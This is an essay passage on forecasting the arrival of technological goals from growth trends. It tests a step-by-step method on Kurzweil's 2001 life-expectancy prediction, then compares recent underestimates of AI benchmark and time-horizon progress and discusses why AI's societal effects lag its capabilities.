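Some failures are also better evidence of difficulty than others. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, points out that a failure can mean either that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad. If all the past work went into one approach that could never have succeeded, its failure is weak evidence about D, and the forecaster should cut off less of the distribution. Sometimes people know more than the model includes. Cotton-Barratt notes that nobody expects another $100 to finish fusion today, because everyone can see that the reactors aren't close.

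### A procedure, tried on a forecast from 2001

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people's expected remaining years would stop shrinking. The programmer Dan Luu later examined this forecast in a review of futurists' records. It is a good test case for predicting a date from a growth rate.

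1. Name the goal as a threshold that somebody else could check. Kurzweil's forecast does this well, with a rate above one year per year by 2011. A threshold binds sceptics too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named a Millennium Prize problem solved by AI as the time to panic. He complains of people who now choose a new test whenever AI passes the last one.

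2. Estimate the work already done and the work still needed, in units of the input that is growing. Counting finished sub-questions is a poor substitute, because one of them may contain nearly all the difficulty. A routine part of known size sets a minimum for D, and a slow method that is sure to work sets a maximum. Kurzweil put the current gain at "almost a half a year every year". Luu gives 0.2 years for the United States and 0.3 for the world, where much of the gain came from poorer countries catching up. American gains therefore had to grow fivefold, not twofold, and nobody knew how much research that would take.

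3. Look for parts that the input doesn't speed up. Faster gene sequencing doesn't make patients age faster, so a trial of a drug that is meant to lengthen life still has to wait to see who dies.

4. Check what past doublings of the input bought. Equal gains point to a straight line, and growing gains to something faster. Luu notes that life expectancy since 1950 had risen in roughly a straight line, with a tendency to slow down, though computing and medical research had both grown enormously. Kurzweil instead compared three centuries, with gains of a few days a year in the eighteenth, a couple of weeks in the nineteenth and almost half a year at the time of writing. On a straight line the yearly gain never changes, so life expectancy would never cross his threshold.

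5. Ask whether a new method could replace the curve. Kurzweil was counting on several, including genomics and replacement organs grown from a patient's own cells. That is a legitimate reason to depart from the trend, as AlphaFold showed for protein folding. But the new method is then itself a problem of unknown difficulty, and the forecast can be no more certain than the method's arrival.

By 2016, Luu found, Kurzweil expected to pass the threshold in 2029. The date had moved 18 years in 15.

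### Goals expected too soon

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions about 2009, from a book Kurzweil published in 1999, on a five-point scale. Nine volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Volunteers who later graded his predictions for 2019 judged more than half plainly false.

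Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 on another list. Luu checked a list that an admirer had cited as 86% accurate and found it 7% accurate. The gap comes partly from differences in the lists and scoring rules. For example, Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be "intelligent" and that local roads would mostly remain conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so the forecast got half marks even though the only change it predicted hadn't happened.

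A score of 30% is still respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead, and Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Some of the misses were only late. A reader who checked the 2019 predictions in 2020 found that those about speech recognition and live translation had come true in the previous few years, but saw no sign of carbon nanotube chips.

Luu traces the errors to the assumption that nearly everything grows exponentially, at a rate that keeps rising. Even for chips, Kurzweil extrapolated the curve without looking at what produced it. Engineers at the time widely expected shrinking transistors to soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and Luu recalls that undergraduate courses covered this. The better forecasters in Luu's review, such as Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft, knew their subject in depth. But Luu picked them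 from memory as people with good records, so the comparison is only weak evidence that expertise helps.

### Goals expected too late

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. In August 2025, Todd had estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests.

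The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given major progress of this kind a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a wide gap between problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight, a bottleneck that turned out to be small.

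Todd's forecasts of test scores were wrong partly because Todd hadn't fully appreciated that, at a steady rate of growth, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Measuring progress in odds, which also works near the top of the scale, shows how large the error was. The forecasts of 32% and 97% imply that the odds of a correct answer would double about every eight months, but they doubled about every two months between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

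The other part was the growth rate. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Ajeya Cotra made a similar choice, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January 2026 she predicted that the best AI model at the end of the year would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. This was a little above the long-run trend. In February Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, already half of her forecast, and it had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least one attempt. Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours.

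The choice of trend greatly affects a forecast, even over one year. Extended from January's best model to the end of 2026, METR's revised trend since 2019 gives about 22 hours, the trend since 2023 gives 45 hours and the trend since 2024 gives 120 hours. Cotra's 80th percentile was below 45 hours. When a trend may have changed, I think a forecaster does better to give each version its own probability than to average them, since the average can describe a pace that nobody expects.

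Cotra also gives a reason the difficulty curve might flatten. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split into parts, and a project that takes years of work can nearly always be split. If an AI agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of such agents might handle projects of almost any size, and horizons measured in one person's working time would grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

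Kurzweil's errors need different corrections from Todd and Cotra's more recent ones. Kurzweil often had a growth rate but no measured link between the input and the goal. Todd and Cotra had measurements of the level itself but underestimated how fast it would rise. Their experience covers a short period of unusually fast progress, mostly on tasks with easily checked answers, so it doesn't show that forecasters are generally too cautious. By Todd's account, events have moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace in the aggressive scenario *AI 2027*.

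### When capability arrives before its effects

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so a trend measured on the first kind may not hold for the second.

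People have bought and used AI sooner than forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. This is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view, because a company can buy a tool in a day and still take years to reorganise its work around it, but it suggests that slow purchasing isn't what delays AI's effects.

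Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who stop the analysis there without asking whether drug testing can also become faster, for instance through computer simulation or changes in regulation. In the earlier worked example, if a seven-year trial had to follow the discovery, every date would move seven years later and the chance would stay at 5% a year. Shortening the trial to three years would bring every date forward by four years, about as much as making the researchers sixteen times as productive from the start.
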